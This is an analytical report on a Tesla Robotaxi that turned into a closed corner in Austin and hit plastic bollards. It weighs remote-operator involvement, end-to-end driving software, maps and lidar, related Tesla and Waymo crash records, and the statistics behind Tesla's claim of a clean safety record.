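With remote advice, a person outside the car supplies information or suggests a manoeuvre while the ADS drives. With remote driving, that person steers, brakes and accelerates. SAE J3016, the standard that defines Level 4 and the other levels of automation, makes the same distinction, as Brad Munchen explains in Motorhead. Companies usually call the first "remote assistance" and the second "teleoperation".

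Munchen accepts that remote driving doesn't by itself disqualify Tesla's cars from Level 4. A car that stops safely and then waits for someone to move it has arguably not needed a human fallback, though it is of little use as a taxi until that person connects.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. One reply came from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that the company's remote staff can help a truck deal with an unusual road closure, for example, but cannot steer or brake it. The truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. A 2023 industry best practice that Aurora helped write makes the same distinction between advising a vehicle and driving it.

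The ADS can therefore refuse advice. Waymo gave Senator Edward J. Markey the example of a car that held back from a path its remote operator had suggested because it had spotted a cyclist about to cross it. But bad advice can still lead to a bad manoeuvre, even though the ADS does all the steering. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Markey's office.

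### Tesla's letter to Markey

Tesla said in a letter of reply on 26 March 2026 that operators help only when the automated driving system or a rider requests it. The request joins a queue, and internal software assigns it to an operator in Austin or in Palo Alto, California. The operator can talk to the rider, send guidance to the car, or change its path or destination. The operator can also send single commands, including a "forward/reverse nudge", which moves the car a short distance at low speed.

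The operator may drive the car directly, but only as "the last resort," according to Tesla. The company said this lets staff move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. The operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla gave a slightly stricter condition, that the car must be stationary when direct input begins. The system also checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts commands.

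The nudge is hard to classify because Tesla doesn't say whether the ADS checks the way ahead during a nudge or can refuse to make one. A nudge is close to remote advice if the ADS can refuse it, and a very short piece of remote driving if it can't. Markey's office reported that every company had promised that its ADS would ignore dangerous advice, but Tesla's published letter refers only to a "carefully validated safety envelope" for remote actions.

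In the letter, Tesla leaves several of Markey's questions unanswered, citing trade secrets. These include questions about delay on the data link and about how often remote staff step in, which none of the seven companies would disclose. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car covers about 4.4 feet at 10 mph but less than a foot at 2 mph, so delay is a more serious problem near Tesla's speed limit than for a car creeping up to a post.

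Markey also asked for a description of any crash that remote assistance had contributed to. Tesla had already reported two such crashes to NHTSA but mentioned neither in its letter. The public learned of them in May. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* dates Tesla's disclosure about remote driving to March 2025, but the letter is from March 2026, nine months after the service opened.

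Waymo's practice is much more restrictive. The company said in a letter dated 17 February that it has never used remote driving. Its operators answer requests from the cars, but the cars resolve most of these themselves before anyone replies. About 70 operators are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, checked in 2025 that the operators' work counted as remote assistance, not remote driving.

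Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. A trained operator can prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training. Electrek argues in *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* that a Tesla operator later hit a tree stump in almost exactly this situation. The comparison is a bit loose, because Waymo reserves the tool for moving a car from a traffic lane to the shoulder of a high-speed road, while the Tesla was at the end of a residential street.

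### The crashes with a remote operator

Tesla had withheld the narratives from its first 17 crash reports, arguing that publication would cause it financial harm, but they became public in May 2026. Electrek noted that a safety monitor was present in all 17 crashes. TechCrunch, in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*, found no clear reason for the change of policy. One refiled report has a March submission date, so Tesla seems to have decided to release the narratives at about the time it left Markey's question about crashes unanswered.

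The earlier of the two crashes that TechCrunch found happened in Austin in July 2025, within weeks of the service's launch. A Model Y had stopped on a street and wouldn't move forward, so the monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over, gradually sped up, turned left, mounted the curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* adds that the monitor had minor injuries.

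Before the January 2026 crash, also in Austin, a monitor asked for help with navigation. *Report 13781-14043* (2026), a copy of the federal entry, says that the remote operator took over while the car was stationary and drove it straight ahead into a temporary barricade at a construction site. The car hit the barricade at about 9 mph, scraping its front-left fender and tire. The crash happened at 3:44 a.m., and darkness may have made the barricade harder to see on camera, though the narrative doesn't mention visibility. A Tesla employee was in the car during both crashes.

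In May, an unoccupied Model Y stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston. *Report 13781-15395* (2026) says the car went onto a grassy slope while receiving remote support, then hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph as the operator tried to recover the car.

Two more crashes followed in August, both involving empty cars in tight spaces. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model Y in Dallas that had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. An operator took control and touched the SUV at 0.40 mph. In Austin, an operator driving another Model Y through an alley, between a utility pole and a dumpster, hit the dumpster at about 1 mph. The Austin crash matches the city and month of the clip, but it can't be the same collision because the car had no passenger and hit a different object.

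Lambert counted these five crashes in October, when Tesla had 36 Robotaxi crash reports on file. Munchen also counted five in late November, when there were 43 reports. Both used the same federal file, so their agreement supports their reading of it but doesn't show whether Tesla disclosed every case.

The table shows what each report says about the operator's role.

| Crash | Tesla's wording in the narrative | Driver or operator field |
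| --- | --- | --- |
| Metal fence, Austin, July 2025 | Operator "took over vehicle control" | No remote operator listed |
| Barricade, Austin, January 2026 | Operator "took over vehicle control" | "None" |
| Tree stump, Houston, May 2026 | ADS "was being supported remotely" | Remote |
| Parked SUV, Dallas, August 2026 | Operator "remotely took control" | Remote |
| Dumpster, Austin, August 2026 | Operator "was in control" | Remote |

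Munchen writes that all five narratives describe a remote human driving. This slightly overstates the Houston narrative, in which Tesla mentioned support and recovery but never said that the operator took control. The "Remote" entry doesn't settle whether the operator was driving. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), which defines the fields in the file, applies this entry to anyone outside the car who can provide "remote driving, fallback, and/or assistance". Remote driving is still the most natural reading of the Houston narrative, since the operator was recovering the car when it hit the stump, but the operator could also have been sending nudges. The file therefore supports four certain cases of remote driving and one probable case.

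The January report contradicts itself. It uses "None", which NHTSA reserves for crashes in which no individual was responsible for any part of the driving, but its narrative describes a remote operator controlling the car.

Tesla also marked the ADS as "verified engaged" for all five, as Motorhead points out. That may be correct even though remote operators were driving, because under the order's 30-second rule, a car that was driving itself 20 seconds before an operator hit something still counts. The label would be harder to explain if an operator had been driving for more than 30 seconds, unless Tesla considers the ADS engaged while an operator drives. The narratives don't include how long any of the operators had been in control.

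Lambert stresses that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, but the data includes only collisions. A takeover that frees a car without hitting anything produces no crash report, so nobody outside the company can tell whether five crashes is a lot. Munchen compares Tesla with Waymo and Zoox, whose more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021 include none that describes a remote operator driving. Both companies say that their operators don't drive the cars, so the comparison shows a difference in how the companies work and little about how well Tesla's operators drive.

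### Comparing the clip with those crashes

The bollard collision looks a lot like the known cases. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took control. The Model Y had also stopped, apparently unable to find a way out, and then moved slowly into a fixed object. Tesla says it keeps remote driving available for cars in a "compromising position", and a car stuck inside a curb extension fits that description well.

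A remote operator who recognised the posts as flexible plastic might have decided that bending two of them was better than leaving a passenger stranded at an intersection. The back-and-forth movements that Electrek described could also fit a remote operator's involvement, since a few nudges forward and in reverse would look roughly like that from the passenger seat.

Moving slowly and getting stuck don't indicate that a remote operator was driving, however, because an ADS working alone could have made all the same movements. An ADS recalculates its path as its view of the surroundings changes, and if it can't find a clear path, it may edge the car one way, stop and try another. Tesla has reported similar low-speed crashes with the ADS driving. *Report 13781-13645* describes a Model Y in Austin in January 2026 that encountered a blocked alley, began to reverse and backed into a wooden utility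 pole at 1 mph. *Report 13781-13644* describes a car in the same city and month that crashed at 4 mph while driving itself through a narrow gap between a tow truck and a parked car.

The short wait reported in press accounts is some evidence against remote driving. Under Tesla's procedure, the car must ask for help, the software must assign an operator, and the operator must connect and look at the scene. The operator is then supposed to try every other remedy before taking control. Waymo says that even advice takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The reported wait leaves very little time for all of Tesla's steps, although the estimates are rough and the car could have asked for help before the rider began filming.

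The same objection is much weaker against a nudge or an approval. An operator who was already connected could send either one almost immediately.

The car was also carrying a passenger, unlike in any of the five reported cases. Tesla may prefer not to drive occupied cars remotely, but its letter contains no such rule, and five crashes are too few to establish a pattern. The press accounts don't mention an operator's voice in the cabin either, but this is only weak evidence against an operator's involvement. Tesla says the audio link is for helping riders who ask, and an operator answering a request from the car might have no reason to speak.

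The frequency of remote driving in other crashes is only a rough guide to whether it happened in this one. Munchen counts 24 driverless Tesla crashes through September 2026. Three of them, or one in eight, are among the five cases with a remote operator. But the 24 also include crashes in which another vehicle hit the Tesla. The proportion is probably higher among cars that got stuck and then slowly hit something, which are more relevant here.

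Direct remote driving seems the least likely of the three explanations, mainly because of the short wait. It is much harder to tell whether the ADS acted alone or on an operator's nudge or approval, because the two would look identical from inside the car.

Remote involvement could explain how the car left the triangular curb extension, but it is a poor explanation for the wrong turn that took the car in. An operator can take control only when the car has stopped or nearly stopped, and the coverage describes an ordinary right turn at an intersection, with no stop for a handover. An operator could have caused the turn indirectly by altering the route, but nothing in the coverage suggests this.

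### Records that would settle it

Tesla's operator logs would be the most direct evidence. The company told Markey that it logs all remote actions throughout each session. Any entry for this ride should show when the car requested help, when an operator connected and which commands the operator sent. If the logs are complete and contain no session for the car at that time, the ADS was driving without a remote operator.

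Investigators could check the logs against the car's own control data, which should show whether the steering and acceleration commands came from the ADS or over the data link, and how fast the car was moving when they arrived. This would be especially useful if an operator had sent only an approval or a nudge, since investigators would then want to know whether the ADS still detected the posts as the car moved off.

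Neither record is public, although NHTSA could demand both. Tesla's letter says vehicle data stays inaccessible without a safety-critical event, the user's consent or a legal requirement. The rider might be able to help by consenting, but Tesla would still have to agree to release the data.

A longer version of the video could help show whether a remote operator was driving. Tesla says a remotely driven car can't exceed 10 mph. If the Model Y accelerated smoothly past that speed just after the posts, without another pause, the ADS was probably driving by then. An operator could still have handed back control within a second or two of the impact.

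If Tesla filed a crash report, its narrative is the record the public is most likely to see. A statement there that an operator had taken control would settle the question. If Tesla wrote only that the ADS hit the posts, that would be fairly good evidence against remote driving, because Tesla has disclosed remote driving even in a contact at 0.40 mph. It would be weaker evidence that no operator had approved or prompted a manoeuvre, because none of the five narratives clearly describes a crash involving only that kind of help, and Tesla may not mention it.

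## Why the car stopped and then drove through

The car made two mistakes, which may have had different causes. It turned into a corner closed to traffic, and then it hit the posts on its way out. If the ADS was driving without remote help, it probably misread the road layout during the turn and then stopped because it had detected something at the posts. The reason it moved forward again is less clear. The software may have treated the posts as something the car could push through, or it may have misjudged the gap between them.

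### From camera images to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the traditional design for automated driving, in which several programs run one after another. Perception software detects objects and finds the drivable part of the road, often with help from a detailed stored map. Prediction software estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning software chooses a path, and control software converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. If a car built this way hits a post, engineers can check whether the perception software missed the post or the planning software chose a path through it anyway.

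Tesla replaced this chain with one neural network in version 12 of Full Self-Driving, released in 2024. Elluswamy (2026) explained in a February talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, that the network takes in video from eight cameras, the car's speed and steering, sound, and navigation instructions. It produces a steering command and an acceleration or braking command 36 times a second. Engineers call such a system "end-to-end".

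Elluswamy defends the design by arguing that separate programs lose information when they pass results to each other, especially about how uncertain a measurement was. The drawback is that the network can drive without making a list of objects. It can respond to the pixels that make up a post without labelling them as a post, so there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the car saw it.

Tesla has a partial way around this. Elluswamy (2026) gave a second talk under the same title in June and said the network can also produce road boundaries, detected vehicles, a 3D reconstruction of the scene and written descriptions. Engineers use these extra outputs to trace a bad manoeuvre back to whatever the network got wrong about the scene. The car doesn't have to produce all of them while driving, but if Tesla kept the camera footage from Austin, it could probably rerun the network on that footage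 and check whether the posts appear in the reconstruction. If they do, that would be good evidence that the network detected them, but it wouldn't quite prove that they influenced the steering, because a network can represent an object correctly in one output and make little use of it in another.

According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a system of this kind first learns to imitate human drivers, and engineers then train it with reinforcement learning, often in simulation, by rewarding good outcomes. Elluswamy said in February that Tesla penalizes collisions in its simulator. The car's tendency to avoid posts is therefore at least partly learned, and other learned tendencies can outweigh it.

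Some developers add a fixed safeguard. In NVIDIA's design, a conventional rule-based system runs alongside the network and takes over when confidence drops, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Elluswamy's talks describe no equivalent at Tesla. Each Tesla has two computers that run copies of the network and check each other, but Elluswamy presented this mainly as protection against hardware failure. Two copies of the same network would probably make the same mistake about the same posts.

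The rate of 36 commands a second could also help explain the car's hesitation. The network would have issued about 180 commands during a five-second wait. If going forward and going back looked about equally good or bad, a small change in the camera images could have changed the command from one to the other. The car would then have crept back and forth much as Electrek described, although small commands from a remote operator could have produced the same movement.

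It is not certain which software version the car was running. In June 2026 Tesla said it had unified the model used for Robotaxi, Full Self-Driving and a parking feature called Actually Smart Summon, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026). Tesla's statements about its customers' software are therefore a reasonable guide to Robotaxi in August, though the taxis could have been running a different build. In the same notes, Tesla listed expanding "reasoning" to all driving behaviours as a future improvement, so the step-by-step reasoning about blocked roads that Elluswamy demonstrated may not yet have been working in the cars.

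### What Tesla discloses about its maps

Electrek wrote that Tesla does not use the detailed prior maps Waymo relies on, so its cars have to work out the road layout as they drive. These maps, made in advance, show where lanes, curbs and other fixed features are.

Teslas do use maps when driving. In June, Elluswamy listed "maps and navigation" among the network's inputs, and Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* summarizes an earlier post that also mentions navigation maps. On the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page of the Model Y owner's manual, Tesla says the system relies primarily on cameras but is more accurate with the most recent map data.

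Tesla doesn't say in any of these accounts how detailed the maps are. They might contain little more than roads and turns, or they might include individual lanes. The accounts also leave out how much weight the network gives the map when it conflicts with the camera images, and whether Tesla prepares extra map data for the areas where Robotaxi operates.

A map could have contributed to the wrong turn. An out-of-date map might still show a turn lane that the city has closed. Even a correct instruction to turn right could lead the car into the triangle if it came at the wrong moment and the pavement ahead looked open.

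In its October 2025 release notes for version 14, reproduced by Electrek (2025), Tesla said it had moved navigation and routing into the vision network "for real-time handling of blocked roads and detours". In principle, a car with this software should be able to detect that its way is blocked and reroute. The Austin car either didn't do this or couldn't find a new route it could start from inside the triangle.

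### Whether the car detected the posts

The Next Web wrote that the car had to identify a fixed obstacle with its onboard computer and "this time it did not". But Electrek considers it fairly clear that the car detected the posts, because the car stopped for them several times, and attributes the failure to the car's decisions.

The repeated stops support Electrek's view that the car detected the bollards. A car could stop there once by coincidence, perhaps for a pedestrian or because the software had lost its route, but is unlikely to do so repeatedly.

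But a network can detect something thin and upright without recognizing it as a barrier, since a thin object could be a post, a weed or a shadow. The Next Web's account fits the stops if it meant that the car failed to recognize the posts as a barrier, but the stops make the account unlikely if it meant that the cameras or software missed the posts completely.

The car might also have detected the posts and then lost track of them, though this is not especially likely. An object right in front of the bumper can be partly hidden from cameras mounted higher up, and the network would then have to rely on what it had recorded moments earlier. In both talks, Elluswamy gave 30 seconds of stored history as an example of what driving requires. The press accounts suggest that the car waited only several seconds, so the posts should still have been in the network's recent history if Tesla's system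 keeps anything close to 30 seconds.

Version 14.3, which Tesla released earlier in 2026, improved the part of the network that processes images, including its understanding of 3D geometry. Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions* also reports that the update cut the system's reaction time by a fifth. A faster reaction might have helped during the turn, but it was irrelevant to the collision because the car had been standing in front of the posts for seconds.

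### How a closed corner could look like a lane

Electrek's explanation for the turn is that the car mistook the triangle for a right-turn lane and committed to it. This is plausible because many large intersections have a separate right-turn lane that curves around the corner. A triangle of ordinary pavement on the inside of a turn can look similar, particularly from an angle where the posts on the far side don't appear to form a continuous line. The explanation is more likely if the car drove a long way down the hatched shoulder, as an Electrek reader suggested, because it would have been treating closed pavement as a lane well before it reached the corner.

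Nebot and Berrio Perez provide some indirect support. They find that Tesla's system is very good at handling immediate problems close to the car but weaker at planning further ahead. It reportedly prepares late for turns that require several lane changes and is inconsistent at choosing a lane early. A car that prepares too late for a right turn could end up cutting across the corner. But Nebot and Berrio Perez were writing about the version for private owners, and they say the lane-choice problem is most noticeable in countries that drive on the left. They also credit the early Austin service with particular strength at complicated intersections, which counts slightly against treating poor advance planning as a general weakness.

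The car could also have taken the shortest smooth path around the corner simply because the pavement looked clear, without mistaking the triangle for a lane. Human drivers cut corners, and the network was trained partly to imitate them. A recording of the path the software had planned before the turn would help distinguish the two explanations. If that path ran along the middle of the triangle and out the other side, it would suggest that the software was treating the triangle as a lane.

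A misread lane could explain the turn, but it doesn't explain why the car drove into the posts after stopping at them, when it had new information.

### Why it went forward

The network may have treated the posts as safe to push through. Elluswamy likes to illustrate this kind of decision with a large puddle. Driving through it and entering the oncoming lane to avoid it are both undesirable, but the network steers around it if the oncoming lane is visibly empty. Tesla wants the network to learn these trade-offs because engineers can't write a rule for every situation.

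The same kind of trade-off could have produced the Austin collision. Touching a flexible post is a minor problem compared with reversing into an intersection or leaving the car stuck. Reinforcement learning could make a car more likely to accept such contact, since the training can reward it for needing less human intervention, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Tesla hasn't said how it balances that reward against minor contact with an object.

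The simpler possibility, from Carscoops' account, is that the car was trying to fit between two posts. In that case, the software miscalculated whether the car would fit and never planned to hit anything. A Model Y is more than six feet wide, so measuring the gap would show whether it was slightly or far too narrow. None of the press accounts gives the spacing.

A misjudged gap fits the slow final movement and the contact with a post on each side. It fits less well with the car continuing after an audible thud, although by then the front of the car was already between the posts and stopping would have left it stuck.

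The network may also have found no acceptable way to back up, although Tesla's software can reverse. In June, Elluswamy showed a car backing up a long way on a narrow mountain road in China until another car could pass. His examples were selected successes from cars with a human driver in them ("I showed a lot of success cases"). But the Austin Robotaxi that backed into a utility pole in January had also started to reverse on its own, so the ability isn't limited to private cars.

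At the Austin corner, reversing could have meant backing into moving traffic with a poor view of it. That would be a good reason not to reverse and would explain the long wait. It wouldn't fully explain the collision, because the car could have stayed stopped and requested help. For the car to move forward, the software must also have lost track of the posts, treated them as passable or misjudged the gap.

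Tesla could test most of this in its simulator, which, according to Elluswamy, can replay a recorded scene with newer software and change the objects in it. The table shows how well each explanation fits the clip and what would help confirm it.

| Explanation | Turn into the closed corner | Collision with the posts | Useful test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The software did not detect the posts | Possible | Unlikely, given the repeated stops | Run the network again on the original video |
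| It read the corner as a turn lane | Likely | Does not explain it | Look at the planned path before the turn |
| It judged the posts safe to push through | Does not explain it | Plausible | Replay the scene with rigid posts |
| It judged the gap wide enough | Does not explain it | Plausible | Measure the gap and compare it with the 3D reconstruction |
| It found no acceptable way back | Does not explain it | Contributing cause at most | Check the rear camera for traffic |

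### Plastic and concrete

Electrek asked readers to imagine the same behaviour with concrete bollards, a street-festival barricade or a work zone with people behind the posts. It then said that "the car can't tell plastic from concrete." The clip doesn't establish this, because it shows one car hitting plastic posts, and there is no comparable clip of a car with the same software approaching concrete ones.

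The car may have gone forward because the network had learned that posts of this kind bend. Flexible posts have a thin tube, reflective bands and a small base on the pavement, so a network trained on enough examples could learn to treat them differently from thick concrete bollards. Neither cameras nor lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can measure stiffness, so with either sensor the software would have to infer the material from shape and appearance.

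Electrek's worry is still reasonable. Tesla has published no evidence that its cars can reliably tell plastic posts from solid ones, and a car that pushes through posts needs to be right about them every time. It also needs to be right about what is behind them, because posts often mark a space where pedestrians stand or workers have left a hole. Knowing that a post is plastic doesn't make it safe or legal to drive through.

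A simulated replay with concrete bollards in place of the plastic posts would help test Electrek's claim. The claim would be wrong, at least for this case, if the car stopped and stayed there. If the car drove into the concrete as well, the problem would be much more serious than the clip suggests.

### What a detailed map or lidar would have changed

TechRadar wrote that the incident appeared to point to a problem with Tesla's mapping rather than its sensors. The Next Web repeated this and added in the same paragraph that the car had failed to identify the obstacle. The two explanations are compatible, because a car without a detailed map has to recognize a closed corner from its cameras and may fail to do so.

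A detailed map would probably have helped with the turn. The posts had been there for years, so the map could have shown the corner as closed, and the software could have ruled out the triangle before the car got close enough to see the posts clearly. The map would have been less useful once the car was inside. It could have confirmed that the way ahead was closed, but the software would still have had to choose between reversing, waiting and pushing through.

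Lidar might have helped if the car was trying to fit between the posts. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* explains that Waymo's cars use a spinning lidar unit on the roof, along with radar, to build a detailed 3D model of their surroundings. Such a model should show thin posts clearly and measure the gap between them accurately, which might have shown that the car wouldn't fit. Electrek argues that "you don't fix that with a better sensor", because the car had already detected the posts. That argument holds if the software judged the posts safe to push through.

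Tesla also says that sensors aren't the main difficulty. When asked in February why the company was so sure about using only cameras, Elluswamy said that self-driving is "an AI problem" and that cameras supply enough information. Electrek and Tesla therefore agree more than usual on this point, but if the cameras did supply enough information in Austin, Tesla's software used it poorly.

Waymo's cars have lidar and detailed maps, and they have still driven into barriers. Waymo issued a recall over chains and gates in 2025. Before the recall, NHTSA asked the company about seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, according to Waymo's report to the agency, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo later told NHTSA about nine more. None of the 16 caused an injury. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its system detected or responded to the objects.

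That explanation covers both sides of the argument about the Austin clip, and Waymo had all the data from its own cars. The company said it was already working on the problem when NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024. It finished updating the fleet in December 2024 and filed the recall in May 2025. Waymo wrote that the update had significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions, which is a weaker claim than saying it had eliminated them.

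A later Waymo recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles that could drive through freeway construction zones at speed. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo wrote that its software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

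The freeway cases were potentially much more dangerous than a slow push through plastic posts. They are weaker evidence about how useful a map would have been in Austin, because roadworks are temporary and may not be on a stored map. Part of Waymo's remedy was to get better at identifying planned construction zones in advance, which suggests that the company still values prior information.

Waymo's recall over flooded roads is the closest match to Electrek's account of the bollard crash. On faster roads, a Waymo car could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The software detected the hazard but didn't respond strongly enough, a problem that better sensors wouldn't fix in any company's car.

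### Other Teslas that hit bollards, gates and chains

NHTSA had already investigated Teslas that hit bollards, but those cars were using Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner use a phone to bring the car a short distance across a parking lot or private property. The owner has to watch the car and can stop it. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) covers an estimated 2,585,000 vehicles and lists 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, with no injuries. The cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short parking bollards.

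Most of the incidents happened early in a session, when the car was starting to move and either the system or the person with the phone failed to detect something or respond to it. Tesla sent out six software updates, four of which dealt with blocked or obscured cameras after two cars hit parked vehicles in snow. An update in February 2025 improved the response to moving gates with an "occupancy" network, which estimates which parts of the space around the car are filled. In November 2025 Tesla added object detections from a separate neural network.

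NHTSA closed the investigation on 3 April 2026 because the incidents were rare and minor. Fewer than 1% of the millions of sessions had led to an incident. The agency did not order a recall, but it wrote that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

The Summon investigation gives The Next Web's view some support. Tesla responded to a collision with a gate by improving how its software reconstructs objects, so at least some of its low-speed collisions probably began with perception errors. Also, if Summon needed detections from a separate network at the time of the November update, then not every Tesla feature used a single network from cameras to steering.

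The Austin crash differs too much from the Summon crashes to be treated as a repeat of them. Short bollards can be below a camera's view, while flexible road posts are usually taller, and some of the Summon crashes involved mistakes by people watching on their phones. Most of the Summon crashes also happened before the unified model of June 2026. But if that model works as Tesla describes, a weakness around posts in parking lots, or a fix for it, could now affect Robotaxi too.

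The Robotaxi that hit a metal chain in September 2025 is a better example of a possible detection failure. According to Platform Aeronaut's copy of the crash report, the car was waiting in the centre turn lane of a five-lane road at 1:25 a.m. When the two oncoming lanes were clear, it turned left into a parking-lot entrance and hit the chain. A safety monitor and a passenger were aboard.

Tesla's narrative includes no stop or hesitation between the turn and the contact. A thin chain across a dark entrance is hard to see, and the monitor evidently didn't prevent the collision either. A detailed map might not have helped, because businesses often put up such chains at night and take them down in the morning. The bollards in Austin were permanent, and the car stopped in front of them, so the two crashes probably had different immediate causes.

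The following month, Tesla listed improved handling of "static and dynamic gates" in its version 14 notes. The Dallas Robotaxi hit a chain seven months later, in May 2026. Unless Tesla's taxis were running different software from its customers' cars, the improvement either didn't extend to chains or wasn't enough.

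## Tesla's claim of an impeccable safety record

On the earnings call of 22 July 2026, two months after the Dallas car hit the chain, Elluswamy described the driverless fleet's growth as "literally exponential while keeping an impeccable safety record", according to Smart Cities Dive. He said Tesla had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities with "zero notable incidents". Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* also quotes him as saying that any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary". Elluswamy took the record as proof that cameras are enough for safe driving, without lidar or detailed maps.

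The record was less broad than its six cities suggest. Tesla had opened in Orlando and Tampa the day before the call and in Miami earlier that month, so nearly all the miles came from Texas. The total leaves out the San Francisco Bay Area, where, as EVwire notes, Tesla still uses a safety driver.

None of the accounts of the call includes a definition of "notable". Dolphin Research's *TSLA (2Q26 Trans)* (2026), a set of notes for investors, paraphrases the claim as "zero major accidents", which is only one possible reading. In April, Elluswamy had said without a qualifier that the unsupervised fleet had had "zero incidents" and that federal filings reflected this, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026). That agrees with Munchen's later count, in which the first driverless crashes date from May, so an unqualified "zero incidents" would have been false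 by July.

### The reports Tesla had already filed

By the time of the call, Tesla should have filed reports on six driverless crashes, three from May and three from June. Electrek described four of them on 20 July, and Alvarez described the other two in August.

| Crash | What the Tesla was doing | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Houston, May | Moving at 2 mph with remote support | It hit a tree stump |
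| Dallas, May | Turning into a parking lot at 5 mph | It hit a metal chain |
| Austin, May | Following a construction truck | The truck stopped, then reversed into it |
| Austin, June | Stopped behind an SUV, by Tesla's account | The SUV reversed into it |
| Austin, June | Waiting at a red light | An SUV changing lanes hit another car and then the Tesla |
| Dallas, June | Parked in an alley | A parked vehicle reversed into it |

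The last two crashes fit Elluswamy's description exactly. The truck and the reversing SUV fit fairly well, although Tesla's own entry for the car's movement in the SUV crash is "Backing". The stump and the chain don't fit at all, because in both cases the Tesla was moving and hit a fixed object. Elluswamy may have had only Tesla's latest monthly filing in mind, which contained just the last two crashes, but his remark was wrong as a description of all the reports on the unsupervised fleet.

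The claim could still be right if a safety monitor was aboard in Houston and Dallas, because those miles would not count as unsupervised. Munchen wrote in Motorhead in July that the cars in that batch had safety drivers in the front passenger seat, but in November counted three driverless crashes for May. The Houston filing, *Report 13781-15395*, supports the later count because it lists a remote operator as the car's only driver or operator. The Dallas case is less certain, but the stump crash is enough to contradict "any reports".

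### How much 380,000 miles can show

Even if the fleet had no notable incidents in 380,000 miles, however "notable" is defined, its incident rate could still be well above zero. If incidents happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore roughly 3/n, or about one incident every 127,000 miles. A fleet with that rate would have a 5% chance of producing the record Elluswamy described.

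The true rate could be far lower, but that can't be established from the record. Human drivers crash less often than once every 127,000 miles on all the benchmarks that writers have used for Robotaxi. *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) cites 229,000 miles per minor collision, from Tesla's safety reports, and 500,000 miles per crash, which it attributes to NHTSA. TechSpot explains that the 500,000 figure covers only crashes reported to the police, and that 200,000 is a more realistic estimate once unreported crashes are included.

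*Tesla's Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents*, from the little-known website Live in the Future, applies the same kind of test and gives a human driver a 34.8% chance of matching Tesla's result. That figure implies a benchmark of about one crash every 360,000 miles.

| Human benchmark | Expected in 380,000 miles | Chance of none | Clean miles needed to beat it at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
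| One crash per 200,000 miles, including unreported ones | 1.9 | 15% | 600,000 |
| One minor collision per 229,000 miles | 1.7 | 19% | 690,000 |
| One crash per 360,000 miles, implied by Live in the Future | 1.1 | 35% | 1.1 million |
| One police-reported crash per 500,000 miles | 0.8 | 47% | 1.5 million |

An average human driver would therefore have had a fair chance of the same clean record on any of these benchmarks. The distance was too short to tell whether Robotaxi is safer or less safe than a human driver.

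The benchmarks differ so much because minor collisions can include events, such as a scrape against a pillar, that few drivers would report to the police. Neither benchmark's definition matches "notable". If Elluswamy meant crashes with injuries, the fair comparison is with human injury crashes. These are rarer, so zero over 380,000 miles would prove less, and Tesla would need many more miles without one to show an improvement.

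The human figures are national averages that include a lot of highway driving, while Robotaxi drives mostly on city streets, where there is more to hit. A human driver on the same streets would probably crash more often than the national average, so this difference makes Tesla look worse in the comparison.

The 3/n limit also assumes a constant rate, but Tesla kept changing the software. According to Dolphin Research, management said on the July call that the active fleet was running an early build of version 15. Some of the 380,000 miles must have come from older versions, so the record for the software then on the road covered fewer miles than that.

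Tesla's supporters can cite far more than 380,000 miles, since customers had driven almost 10 billion miles with Full Self-Driving by April, according to Elluswamy. Those miles are useful for finding unusual situations and training the software, but they don't show how often the cars would have crashed alone, because a human driver was there to take over. A June letter to NHTSA from the Office of Senator Markey (2026) also objected to "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety data.

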